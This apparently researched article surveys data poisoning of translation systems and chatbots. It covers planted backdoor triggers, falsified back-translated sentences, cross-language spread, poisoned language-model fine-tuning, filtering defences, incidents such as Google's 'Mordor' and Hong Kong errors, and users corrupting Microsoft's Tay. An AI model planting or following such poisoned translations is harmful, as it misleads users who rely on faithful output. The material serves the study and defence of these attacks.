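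Much cruder damage can also leave BLEU scores almost unchanged. Li, Hu and Luo (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation to Truncate Translation*, taught systems to cut a translation short whenever the source sentence contained a particular rare symbol or word. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the attack worked more than 99% of the time and lowered BLEU by less than one point on normal sentences. This is a backdoor in the stricter sense, because someone has to put the trigger into the sentence.

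Xu and colleagues compared three network designs. The Transformer, which most language models now use, scored highest on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, but also produced the false translation most readily. Three designs are too few to establish a general rule, but a system that learns more from each correct sentence pair plausibly also learns more from each false one.

### What a second round of training did

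Xu and colleagues also poisoned a system during its first training, then fine-tuned it on clean news commentary plus between 2 and 1,024 correct translation pairs for "immigrants". After the fine-tuning, the attack succeeded in producing "illegal immigrants" at most 3% of the time.

The 3% figure is an average over poisoning levels from 2 pairs to 8,192. Attacks at the lowest levels would have failed even without fine-tuning, so the heaviest poisoning may have left more than 3% behind. When the new data held four correct pairs or fewer, the false phrase disappeared because the system no longer produced the word "immigrants" at all, not because it had relearned the right translation.

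Fine-tuning on poisoned data overrode correct translations just as easily. The researchers fine-tuned the released version of the 2019 system on the talk transcripts with 32 poisoned pairs added. The attack succeeded nearly 80% of the time, although the system's original corpus held thousands of correct translations of the word. When the same kind of system was trained from scratch, the attack needed between 2,048 and 4,096 poisoned pairs to reach that success rate.

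Xu and colleagues therefore advise developers to focus on keeping the fine-tuning data clean, and to include verified translations of names and phrases that attackers might target. These translations protect only the names and phrases that a developer has thought of.

### Falsified text in one language only

Good sentence pairs are scarce, so developers create more from plentiful single-language text through back-translation. To train a German-to-English system, they have an English-to-German system translate ordinary English sentences, then add the resulting pairs to the corpus. The German is machine-made and sometimes clumsy, but people wrote the English, which is the language the new system learns to produce.

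Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, asked whether an attacker who could plant only English sentences could still falsify translations. Simply planting a sentence that contains "reprobate Albert Einstein" would not normally work, because the English-to-German system usually translates "reprobate" as well. The German and English sentences then match, so the new system does not learn to add "reprobate" where the German only mentions Einstein.

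However, translation systems sometimes leave words out. The researchers asked two commercial systems to translate a sentence containing "winner of the Nobel Prize reprobate Albert Einstein" into German, French and Chinese. "Reprobate" was missing from five of the six results. When back-translation drops the word, the insult remains only on the English side of the pair, and the German side just mentions Albert Einstein. Xu and colleagues wrote the same kind of false pair by hand, but here the developer's own software creates it through an error that would usually do little harm.

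Wang and colleagues compared two versions of the attack. In the simple version, injection, they added the planted word to English sentences about the target regardless of the back-translation. In the selective version, smuggling, they used only sentences from which the reverse system had dropped the word. They added 1,024 falsified sentences to a training set of about 200,000 real pairs and 200,000 English sentences.

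| Planted phrase | Word dropped, simple version | Success, simple version | Success, selective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dopey Albert Einstein" | 6.8% | 68.8% | 50.4% |
| "madman Van Gogh" | 19.4% | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| "wholesome cigarette" | 1.7% | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| "flat earth" | 3.1% | 2.6% | 40.1% |

The simple version did surprisingly well on the first three phrases, given that the reverse system had translated the planted word in most of the sentences. It worked mainly through the English context. "Dopey" occurred only once in the clean data, so after training on hundreds of planted sentences, the system treated it as a normal word to put before "Albert Einstein". The simple version failed on "flat earth" because the clean data had hundreds of ordinary uses of each word. Only planted sentences with the word missing on the German side could outweigh those examples.

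On "Albert Einstein", the selective version succeeded less often than the simple one (50.4% against 68.8%), and Wang and colleagues do not explain why. The selective version's advantage was clearer with fewer planted sentences. With 64, the simple version succeeded less than 10% of the time for every phrase.

The gap between the simple and selective versions of the attack also widened with more data. Wang and colleagues trained a system on 5 million real pairs and 5 million back-translated sentences, again with 1,024 falsified ones. The simple version of the Einstein attack worked 0.7% of the time, while the selective version had a noticeable effect with 256 or more falsified sentences. An attacker would not need the developer's own reverse system, because sentences chosen with Google Translate did nearly as well. The poisoned system's BLEU score was 33.5, against 33.1 for the clean system.

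As a defence, the researchers repeated the real sentence pairs several times during training to make the back-translated text count for less. In the smaller system, this gave partial protection but lowered the BLEU score by more than 2 points. The drop might be smaller elsewhere, because the real pairs came from talks while the back-translated text and the test came from news, so repeating the real pairs also moved the system away from the kind of text it was tested on. In the larger system, repeating the real pairs eight times stopped the simple version of the attack, but the selective version still succeeded 43% of the time.

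### Filtering out false pairs

Repeating the good data leaves the poisoned examples in the training set. *Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter meant to remove them before training. The filter first matches English words to their German counterparts. It then checks whether sentences containing a recurring English fragment would read more naturally with the fragment deleted or replaced by a more usual translation. If so, it discards those sentence pairs.

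In German–English translation, the filter cut the success rate of attacks that insert a single word, as in "illegal immigrants", from 89.1% to 20.0%. For the selective kind of falsified English sentence, the rate fell from 63.8% to 10.7%. BLEU hardly changed. But when the attack replaced one word with another, the rate fell only from 57.9% to 40.5%. "We must stop immigrants" is as fluent as "We must help immigrants", so a fluency test can detect little difference. The filter is therefore weakest against attacks like the original "stop refugees" one, where the false sentence means the opposite of the true one.

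It also depends on the language. For Czech–English, the rate for longer inserted phrases fell only from 78.3% to 76.3%. And it needs a good language model for the target language, which many smaller languages lack.

### From one pair of languages to another

A multilingual translation system uses the same parameters for all its languages, so false examples in a neglected language pair can change translations in a well-checked one. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, trained a system for English and five Asian languages on about 99 million sentence pairs and planted 1,024 false ones, all in the Malay–Javanese data. When the system translated test sentences from Indonesian to English, 13% to 20% of the translations contained the planted words, although the researchers had not changed the Indonesian–English data.

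The 20% came from the method that was easiest to detect. The researchers had put Indonesian and English sentences into the Malay–Javanese data, and BLEU for that pair fell from 16.0 to 11.2. A simple language check removed about half of the added sentences. The better hidden methods reached about 13% and left BLEU unchanged. Two native speakers each rated 50 translations in one direction, and scored one system poisoned this way only 0.1 and 0.3 points out of 10 lower than a clean one.

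The effect seems to spread between languages through shared spelling. Malay and Indonesian have many words in common, so a false translation of a Malay word also affects the same word in Indonesian. When the triggers were Tamil words, written in a script that no other language in the system uses, the attack worked in about 62% of translations from Tamil into English or Indonesian and in none from English into Indonesian.

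### Which findings carry over to large language models

The systems described so far were built only to translate. Developers now also build translators from large language models, which train on a vast amount of text before they train on sentence pairs. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have planted false sentence pairs in the training data of such a translator and measured the result, so the evidence is indirect.

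Attackers could still plant sentences in the training data of newer translation models. *Tower+* (2025), a family of translation-oriented language models, gets about a third of the data in one training stage from parallel text. Most of that text comes from OPUS, the public collection that also supplied the corpora for the Malay–Javanese experiment, and a quality-scoring model filters the pairs. TranslateGemma (*TranslateGemma Technical Report*, 2026) is trained on human translations and synthetic ones made by Google's Gemini, and then on scores that other models give to its output. A scoring model that compares both sentences might detect "stop" where the German has "help", the kind of check Xu and colleagues called for.

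Back-translation also remains useful. *Back-Translation Still Matters* (Bathla, Singla and Singla, 2026) used 1,000 sentence pairs and 80,000 untranslated sentences to try to improve a language model's translations to and from Odia and Swahili. Back-translation improved translation into both languages more than training on the extra text alone. As in 2021, the model learns to produce the sentence found on the web, so a falsified sentence would serve as the correct translation. The study did not test for poisoning or count dropped words, on which the selective attack depends.

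Language models cope well with random errors. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes an English–French experiment in which researchers replaced 40% of the French translations with unrelated sentences. The BLEU score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model fell only from 51.95 to 50.37. We can infer little from this about planted pairs, because they repeat the same wrong translation for the model to learn, whereas random errors all differ. BLEU also did not reveal the poison in the older systems.

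Fine-tuning a language model to translate is probably also vulnerable to planted sentences, because the training sets can be tiny. Zhu, Chen and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate* (2024) that 32 sentence pairs were enough to make a language model translate well. The fine-tuning set in *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) has just 100 pairs for many language directions. A few false pairs would make up a large share of such a set, though they would also have to override what the model has already learned about the words.

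*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few poisoned examples can be enough in other tasks. The researchers fine-tuned 12 language models on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught the models to insert a certain name, place, animal or year into poems. With the most effective set-up for each model, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time for 11 of the 12. The average success rate across all set-ups was 38.8%. A stray country name fits more easily into a poem than into a translation, because the source sentence determines what the translation should contain.

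Results conflict on whether poisoning a model in one language affects its output in others. He, Wang and colleagues, in *TUBA*, poisoned the fine-tuning data of language models in one or two languages and report an average success rate of 99% across 26 languages. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test on three models with 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, in English or in Chinese. The planted behaviour did not appear in another language in any of 24 comparisons. The two studies used different models and different poison, and neither was about translation, so it is unclear whether the Malay–Javanese result holds for language models.

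It is also unclear whether fine-tuning on clean data would remove a false translation from a language model, as it did from the older systems. This fine-tuning removed most of the bias that planted comments had caused in small models, but some backdoors in larger models have survived it.

Machine translations are now also used to train language models. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) presents a trillion tokens of pretraining text translated across 36 languages. A false translation learned by one translation system could spread through such a collection to many language models.

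## Were well-known mistranslations caused by sabotage or by bad data?

The researchers who turned "help refugees" into "stop refugees" knew the cause because they had planted it. When a public translation service makes a mistake like that, outsiders see only the wrong output and whatever the company says about it. Two political mistranslations by Google Translate led many people to suspect sabotage. A mistake by Facebook's translator led to an arrest, but it looks like an accident. Neither company has published the training examples behind the errors.

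### "Russian Federation" becomes "Mordor"

In early January 2016, Google Translate began turning the Ukrainian for "Russian Federation" into the Russian for "Mordor", the villain's realm in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. The BBC reported in *Google translated Russia to 'Mordor' in 'automated' error* that it also turned "Russians" into "occupiers" and the surname of Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, into "sad little horse". The US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported in *Google Translate Makes Russia 'Mordor,' Lavrov 'Sad Little Horse'* that it tried "Russians" on 5 January and did not get "occupiers". Ukrainian media had first reported the errors the day before, so some of them lasted at least most of a day.

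Google said the errors had arisen automatically. It told The Independent, for *Google says Russian translation error that referred to politician*, that the service looks for patterns in hundreds of millions of documents and sometimes gets a word wrong because meaning depends on context. The Independent wrote that people protesting against Russia's actions in Ukraine appeared to have inserted the insults, but it offered no evidence of who had done this or how. It compared the insults to "Googlebombing", in which people flood the web with pages that link two terms until a search engine connects them. Lorenzetti (2016), in *Google Translate Mistakes Russia for J.R.R. Tolkein's 'Mordor'*, thought it more likely that the system had picked up words that some Ukrainians already used about Russia after it annexed Crimea.

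Google's statement fits both explanations. A system that learns from patterns in documents would learn "Mordor" whether the writers were joking with their readers or trying to fool Google. Their texts would be poisoned examples only in the second case.

The joke explanation is more plausible for "Mordor" than for Lavrov's name. The system could have learned to link "Russian Federation" with "Mordor" from texts that matched the two, such as an article published in both languages with the nickname only in the Russian version. A few Ukrainian sites could plausibly have supplied these. But news reports in both languages must have contained Lavrov's name thousands of times, and those correct examples should have outweighed any that jokingly called him a horse.

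The errors could also have come from users' suggestions. Google invited volunteers to enter translations and rate those of others. A week before the Mordor reports, Google announced in *Translate Community* (2015) that more than a million people had made 50 million contributions in a year, and that volunteers had provided the translations for almost half of the most common phrases people typed into Google Translate. That is hard to reconcile with Google's statement about Mordor, which said the service "works without the intervention of human translators". However, the BBC reported that it "understands" the errors did not come from users' suggestions, though it did not name its source.

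Earlier political errors in translation between Ukrainian and Russian did not all favour Ukraine. In November 2015, according to RFE/RL, "All-Ukrainian" became "All-Russian". In mid-2015, the "Revolution of Dignity", a Ukrainian name for the uprising that overthrew President Viktor Yanukovych, became "political crisis in Ukraine" in Russian. RFE/RL interpreted this as mocking Russian state propaganda, but the system may have learned the phrase that most Russian-language texts used for the same events.

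Random errors are very unlikely to produce three insults on one theme, so people very probably wrote the words that Google Translate repeated. The public evidence does not show whether they intended to influence its translations.

### "Sad" becomes "happy"

In June 2019, during mass protests in Hong Kong against a proposed law on extradition to China, users noticed that Google Translate was reversing the meaning of a sentence about the territory. Staff at the news agency AFP entered "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China" on the morning of 14 June, and the Chinese translation said "happy" instead of "sad" (AFP report in Hong Kong Free Press, 2019). An hour later the translation was correct. A Google spokesman said that automatic systems can make "unintentional mistakes like translating a negative to a positive".

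A user named Jimmy Lin complained about the error on Google's support forum (Lin, 2019, *Is Google a mouth piece for China?*). A volunteer moderator blamed people who abused the crowdsourced suggestions. The moderator could not read Chinese and had seen no record of such a suggestion, but had tried the sentence in five other languages and found the translations correct. Other users suspected Google of trying to please Beijing. Four days after the error, US Senator Josh Hawley raised a milder suspicion in a letter to Google's CEO, writing that the company might have been negligent, given its financial interest in good relations with China (*Sen. Hawley Sends Letter to Google CEO Regarding Chinese Translation "Mistake"*, 2019).

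In a comment on Language Log's blog post *Google Translate sabotage* (2019), the linguist Mark Liberman suggested how the error could have happened without sabotage. He pointed out that translation systems are strongly influenced by how common word sequences are in the output language, regardless of the source sentence. Much of what people publish in Chinese about territories becoming part of China is celebratory. A system trained on this text could rate "happy to see" as far more likely than "sad to see" before a phrase about such an event. The planted phrase "dopey Albert Einstein" worked in much the same way in the experiments described earlier, except that here the one-sided text would be genuine.

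Neural systems also reverse the meaning of sentences that have nothing to do with politics. Another commenter had given Google Translate an English sentence that began "Barring no major revelations", a slip for "barring any". The French translation left out the "no" and so expressed what the writer had meant.

While the error lasted, one user in Lin's thread tested the pattern "so sad to see X becomes China" and found that only "Hong Kong" and "Tibet" gave the wrong translation. The translation was correct with "United States" in place of X, and also with "England" in place of "China". The user concluded that someone had targeted Hong Kong and Tibet, but AFP found that some other combinations of countries or territories also produced the error. AFP did not list them, and its sentence began differently, so both reports may be accurate.

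An error limited to Hong Kong and Tibet would be consistent with planted examples. It would fit Liberman's explanation equally well, because Chinese official writing is especially one-sided about those places. If the error also occurred with countries unrelated to China, a general weakness in translating "sad to see" would be more likely than either.

The same user thought it suspicious that Google could fix the problem in about three hours. But a quick fix is little evidence of the cause, because a company can override the translation of one sentence without retraining the model. A commenter on Language Log guessed that Google had done this. Another forum user asked whether the mistake was recent and limited to certain places, and a volunteer replied that Google does not disclose such details about its products.

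### Google closes the Contribute feature

Google (2024) announced on a help page dated 31 March 2024 that it had turned off Contribute, the feature that let volunteers supply translations. It said its systems had improved so much that they no longer needed this help, and it did not mention abuse. Users can still send feedback on a translation they think is wrong.

The closure is weak evidence about what caused the earlier errors. Google kept the feature for eight years after the Mordor error and nearly five after the Hong Kong one. It probably would have closed the feature sooner if it had traced either error to volunteers and found no other remedy. Google may also have had reasons for the closure that it did not give.

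### "Good morning" becomes "attack them"

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself holding a coffee and a cigarette beside a bulldozer, with a one-word greeting in Arabic. Facebook translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*, reports that Israeli police confirmed they had arrested him on suspicion of incitement. According to the newspaper Haaretz, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. The bulldozer added to the suspicion because attackers had used such vehicles before. Police realised the mistake during questioning and released the man after several hours.

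*Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'* reports that a Facebook engineering manager told Gizmodo the company's translation systems had "made an error". He apologised to the man and his family but did not explain how the error had happened.

Readers of Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) tried to work it out from the post itself. The word was *yusabbihhum*, roughly "may He give them a morning", which seems to be short for a colloquial blessing. They proposed several causes:

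- **A confusion of letters.** One changed letter gives a word for "may he slaughter them". One missing letter gives another that can mean "hurt them", which is closer to what Facebook produced.
- **A rare meaning.** An Arabic dictionary lists "to attack in the morning" as a sense of the same verb. A commenter who knew the everyday meanings had never come across this one.
- **A gap in the training data.** The expression belongs to spoken Arabic, so the formal texts from which translation systems mostly learn may hardly have contained it.

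These explanations can all be partly true. A system trained on few or no examples of a word has to rely on similar words, and Arabic words with similar spellings can have very different meanings. Missing data is therefore enough to cause a greeting to be mistranslated as a threat. Nobody in the discussion suggested sabotage, and nothing in the case indicates it.

### Which accidental errors do the most harm

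In the audit mentioned earlier, published in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) read 200 German–English pairs from the raw ParaCrawl data and found faults in 77% of them. In 41% of the pairs, the two sentences were not translations of each other. In another 23%, at least one sentence was in the wrong language, and 4% had the same untranslated sentence on both sides.

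To see which faults matter, researchers trained German-to-English systems on a clean corpus of about 83 million tokens per language and added one kind of faulty sentence pair at a time, in amounts from 5% to 100% of the size of the clean corpus. The system trained only on the clean corpus had a BLEU score of 27.2.

| Added sentence pairs | BLEU, 5% added | BLEU, 100% added |
|---|---|---|
| German sentence given as its own translation | 17.6 | 3.2 |
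| Raw web crawl, with all its faults | 27.4 | 17.3 |
| French in place of the English | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Sentences that do not match | 26.5 | 25.3 |
| German words in random order | 26.9 | 25.5 |
| English words in random order | 27.0 | 26.1 |
| French in place of the German | 26.9 | 26.8 |
| English sentence on both sides | 27.2 | 26.9 |

Most faults did surprisingly little damage. Even when half of all the training pairs consisted of mismatched sentences, the system lost only 1.9 points.

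Untranslated German was the exception, because every such pair trains the system to follow the same simple rule of copying the input. When the researchers added copies equal to 20% of the clean corpus, the system returned 60% of the test sentences unchanged. Pairs with English on both sides were nearly harmless, because they train the system to copy only English input, and this system received German.

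Copies can take over the output even when they are a small part of the training set, because of how a system chooses a translation. It usually compares several candidates and prefers the one with the highest total probability, which it gets by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. A sentence has many good translations, so the probability is divided among them. It has only one exact copy, and after the first copied token the rest are almost certain. Suppose a system gives a 5% chance to starting a 20-token copy and 99% to each of the 19 tokens after that, but 80% to each token of the best 20-token translation:

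$$0.05 \times 0.99^{19} \approx 0.041 \qquad\qquad 0.80^{20} \approx 0.012$$

The full copy ends up more than three times as probable as the translation, although the system was very unlikely to begin copying. Khayrallah and Koehn mention experiments by Myle Ott and colleagues in which copies made up less than 2% of the training data but appeared too often in the output, and comparing more candidates made the problem worse.

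Older statistical systems, which mostly count how often phrases correspond, were affected much less. Adding as many copies as there was clean text lowered the statistical system's score from 24.0 to 21.1, while adding the same amount of raw web crawl raised it to 25.2. The neural systems in the study used a design that the Transformer has since replaced, so the exact losses may not apply to current systems. Developers can easily delete exact copies, but near-copies are harder to judge because names and addresses should often stay the same in both languages.

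Unlike the "Mordor" error, these faults lower translation quality in general. For a model to learn one particular wrong translation, its training data has to repeat it. The repetition can come from saboteurs, a popular joke, one-sided news coverage, or older translation software, which tends to make the same mistake each time it translates the same phrase.

### Machine translations on the web

Free translation software has been online since 1997, and much of its output is now on web pages. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) estimated how much by looking for sentences that occur in several languages. They started with pairs of translated sentences that other researchers had found in Common Crawl pages saved between late 2017 and early 2020. By joining pairs that shared a sentence, they collected 6.4 billion different sentences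 in 90 languages. They then used a program to estimate the quality of the translations in eight language directions.

| Languages in which the sentence occurs | Share of sentences in the collection | Average quality score | Average length in English (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 104 |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86 |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71 |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 60 |

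Together, the last three rows show that 57.1% of the sentences with a translation occurred in at least three languages. Only 9.4% of the English sentences and 17.5% of the French sentences in those crawls had a translation in any other language, so the 57.1% does not describe the whole web. It also includes the originals, because the researchers did not try to work out which version came first.

Thompson and colleagues had no direct record of who or what translated each page, but they inferred from the falling quality that machines had produced most of the translations into many languages. The inference is plausible, since few publishers would pay people to translate a short article into eight languages. Linguists who sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic found that "conversation and opinion" rose from 22.5% of those with one translation to 40.1% of those in eight or more languages.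 The researchers looked up a sample from this category and found that most came from shallow advice articles, such as six tips for new boat owners. They suspected that publishers wrote these in English to earn advertising money, then translated them in bulk to earn more.

Smaller languages had more of this material. A translated sentence in the ten languages with the most data appeared in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten with the least. The researchers conclude that machine translations make up a large part of all web text in the smaller languages. They may overestimate this somewhat, because Common Crawl finds new pages by following links, and pages often link to their own translations. The crawls are also more than six years old and predate the chatbots that have since made bulk translation even easier.

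### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Wikipedia has the same problem where a language has few active editors. In September 2025 the committee that oversees Wikipedia's language editions decided to close the one in Greenlandic, which has about 60,000 speakers. According to *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades, and most articles were very short or unintelligible. Outsiders had filled the site with text from experimental translation programs and later from tools such as Google Translate, and the output was often nonsense. One administrator with academic knowledge of the language had been deleting such text. The committee judged that the site could harm Greenlandic by misrepresenting it.

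The administrator, Kenneth Wehr, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to people who could not read it, according to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, an essay by Mattia Zeba. The contributors were apparently trying to help, so their pages count as unintended errors.

Larger Wikipedia editions have more people to catch such mistakes. *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a report by the news site 404 Media about contributors who were paid to translate existing articles with AI. Other editors found invented facts in the translations, restricted several of the contributors and introduced new rules.

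### How a bad translation becomes a training example

A mistake on a page like these can return to the software that made it:

1. Someone runs an English article through a translation program and publishes the result in a small language. The program gets a word wrong.
2. Common Crawl saves the page, or a Wikipedia snapshot includes it.
3. A developer's software matches the sentences with the English originals. As in the Bitextor test, it may well accept a pair with one wrong word.
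4. A new system trains on the pair and learns to produce the wrong word. A chatbot can learn it from the page alone.
5. People use the new system to translate more articles, which repeat the mistake.

The software at the third step may even be biased toward machine translations. Thompson and colleagues tested LASER, a program developers use to find sentence pairs by scoring how closely two sentences match in meaning. It gave machine translations higher scores than professional human ones in all seven language directions they tried, by about 2.8 percentage points on average. People rephrase more freely than machines do, which may make their translations look less exact.

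In the loop above, a system trained to translate into the small language learns to produce machine-made text, whereas back-translation uses such text only as input.

Bad data affects small languages most, partly because it makes up a larger share of their text. Suppose an advertising site publishes 100,000 machine-translated sentences in every language it can. They make up 0.01% of the total in a language with a billion other sentences online, but 25% in a language with 300,000. The translations into the smaller language are also likely to be worse, because the software had less text to learn from. Fewer readers can correct them, and the programs that identify languages and match sentences make more mistakes in small languages. A small Wikipedia may be one of the largest collections of text in its language, which makes it hard for a developer to leave out.

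Zeba calls this a "doom loop", but the essay cites no experiment that followed a Greenlandic system through several rounds and measured the decline. Although the separate steps are well supported, how much worse they make each new system is unknown. Developers can interrupt the loop. The ParaCrawl team told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules for spotting common translation plug-ins removed most of the sentence pairs the team had collected in some small languages. This filtering improves the data but leaves very little of it in those languages.

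### What would tell sabotage from error

The training records would be the best evidence. To investigate "Mordor", Google could have searched its corpus for sentence pairs with "Russian Federation" on the Ukrainian side and "Mordor" on the Russian side, then checked where and when they were published. Hundreds of nearly identical pairs from a few new websites would suggest that someone planted them, while pairs scattered over two years of blogs and news sites would suggest a popular joke. Such a search can miss poisoned examples, because they need not contain the phrase they affect, as the film-review experiment showed.

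Logs of edits and suggestions could show whether many came from new accounts within a few days. Google had this information about its volunteers but has not released it for either case. Wikipedia's edit histories are public, so anyone can check which account added an article and what else it added. This makes an accident there much easier to recognise than one inside a company's data.

Outsiders without access to records can test how far an error extends by changing the name, the verb or the language and checking whether the mistake persists. An error that affects all kinds of sentences suggests a general fault, such as the copying that Khayrallah and Koehn found. Targeted poisoning produces an error in a single phrase, but so can a joke, one-sided writing or a rare word. The "good morning" error also concerned a single word.

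Knowing when an error first appeared would also help distinguish sabotage from bad data. A sudden change soon after a political event gives some reason to suspect a campaign, although genuine writing about the event also increases then. But outsiders seldom have earlier translations of the same sentence to compare.

A developer could also retrain the system without the suspect examples. If the error disappeared, those examples caused it. The developer still wouldn't know why they were written unless someone explained, as Stack Exchange's staff did when users found invented posts in its data.

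## What have users taught chatbots to say?

Some developers train a chatbot on its own conversations, or on users' ratings of its answers. Strangers can then add to the training data just by using the chatbot, without having to put anything on a web page. Microsoft's Tay is the best-known case, although much of what it tweeted may have been unrelated to training.

### Sixteen hours of Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and gave it the slang of an American teenager. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, and expected it to learn more language from the people it talked to. A few hours after the launch, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist,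 misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Tay soon praised Hitler and abused feminists. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. By then it had over 50,000 followers and had sent over 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016).

Microsoft blamed users, telling Quartz in a statement that some had made "a coordinated effort" to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" (*Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*). Two days after the launch, Microsoft's Peter Lee apologised and wrote that the attackers had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He added that Microsoft had built in filters and stress-tested the chatbot beforehand.

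On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online while testing it. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. The repetition looks like an ordinary software fault, not something Tay learned from users.

### How much had Tay learned?

Anyone could make Tay tweet a sentence by telling it to "repeat after me". The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found that many of Tay's nastiest tweets came from such requests. Repeating a sentence on request doesn't require changing a model's parameters, so those tweets aren't evidence of poisoning.

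Other offensive tweets were not copies. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Tay called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer", but within the same 15 hours it tweeted "i love feminism now". IEEE Spectrum concluded that Tay had picked up some of the trolls' language. *Repeat After Me*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that users exploited the repeat command and that reporters found only a couple of odd exchanges that did not involve it.

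The Gervais reply doesn't settle where Tay's offensive material came from, because Tay could have picked it up from the public data it trained on before its launch. The contradictory tweets about feminism suggest that Tay drew on many people's sentences, and they would be surprising if the 4chan campaign had shifted its output as a whole. Microsoft could have investigated by asking the same questions of a copy of Tay saved before the launch. But *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the incident left little technical information about how the training worked. Cinà and colleagues' description of Tay as a real case of poisoning therefore fits at most some of the tweets.

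Users of SimSimi, an older chatbot app, could teach it replies directly. Thailand banned it in 2012 after users taught it to swear and criticise leading politicians.

In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue that Microsoft should have expected trouble with Tay, since nobody can fully predict software that keeps learning from the public. Tay also had no way to judge the credibility of the people teaching it. They think close human monitoring would have kept the offensive tweets from the public, so the attackers would not have known whether they were succeeding. But Tay sent about 100 tweets a minute, so Microsoft would have needed many reviewers or a much slower chatbot.

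### Retraining a chatbot on abuse

Unlike Tay's case, the study by Weeks and colleagues was a controlled test. They had other chatbots play ordinary users and hold 24,000 conversations with each of two small chatbots. They then trained each chatbot further on what its users had written. Developers usually leave the chatbot's own replies out of this training so that it doesn't reinforce its mistakes. The chatbot therefore learns to produce users' words, including abusive ones.

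In some conversations, a hostile program wrote abusive messages, either picking insults at random from an existing collection or generating ones that fitted the conversation. The table shows how often the retrained chatbots gave an abusive reply to an inoffensive message. The researchers built DD-BART themselves, and BlenderBot is an early model from Facebook.

| Conversations with planted abuse | DD-BART, random insults | DD-BART, fitted insults | BlenderBot, random insults | BlenderBot, fitted insults |
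|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 0.08% | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| 10% | 0.58% | 3.42% | 0.28% | 2.66% |
| 30% | 1.52% | 21.98% | 0.56% | 7.60% |

Planting abuse in 1% of conversations hardly changed either chatbot. If Tay worked similarly, the trolls would have had to plant abuse in a large share of its conversations to make it insult people who had said nothing offensive. It took less planted abuse to make the chatbots respond to abuse with more abuse. The true rates are probably somewhat higher than the table shows, because the program that counted abusive replies missed about a third of the abusive texts it was tested on.

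BlenderBot was harder to poison, which the researchers attribute to its earlier training on conversations chosen for qualities such as empathy. It is also the larger of the two models, so its size could also explain the difference. Both are very small by current standards.

### Lee Luda and private messages

A chatbot can learn offensive replies from people who did not intend to train it. In December 2020 the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The company had built it from private messages that people uploaded to its other apps, one of which analysed couples' conversations. Scatter Lab withdrew the chatbot about three weeks later, after it made hostile remarks about lesbians and disabled people. In April 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company for misusing personal data.

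The people who wrote those messages were talking to friends and partners, so any prejudice in them was an unintended error in the training set. Some users tried to provoke Lee Luda, but blocking them would not have removed the prejudice from the messages, and filtering the messages would not have fixed the lack of consent to use them.

### Telling helpers from trolls

Researchers at Meta tried to give a model a way to judge who was teaching it, which Tay lacked. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) simulated users who each sent about ten messages and labelled every one "safe" or "unsafe". The messages came from a collection by paid crowdworkers, who wrote half of it to be hard for a classifier to judge.

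In each experiment, half of the users were "helpers", who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls. The basic kind of troll gave the wrong label 80% of the time, which made about 40% of all the labels false. The researchers trained a classifier on 200 messages, then tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled ones. They averaged the error rates for safe and unsafe messages, so random guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

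The defences start by looking for labels that seem wrong:

1. Divide the training messages into several parts.
2. Train a classifier on all the parts but one, and have it predict the labels in the part left out. Repeat this for each part.
3. Mark every message where the prediction and the user's label disagree.
4. Delete those messages, or delete everything from users with too many disagreements, or do both.
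5. Train the final classifier on what remains.

A further method gives each message a score that also depends on the user's other messages:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha\, f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, g$$

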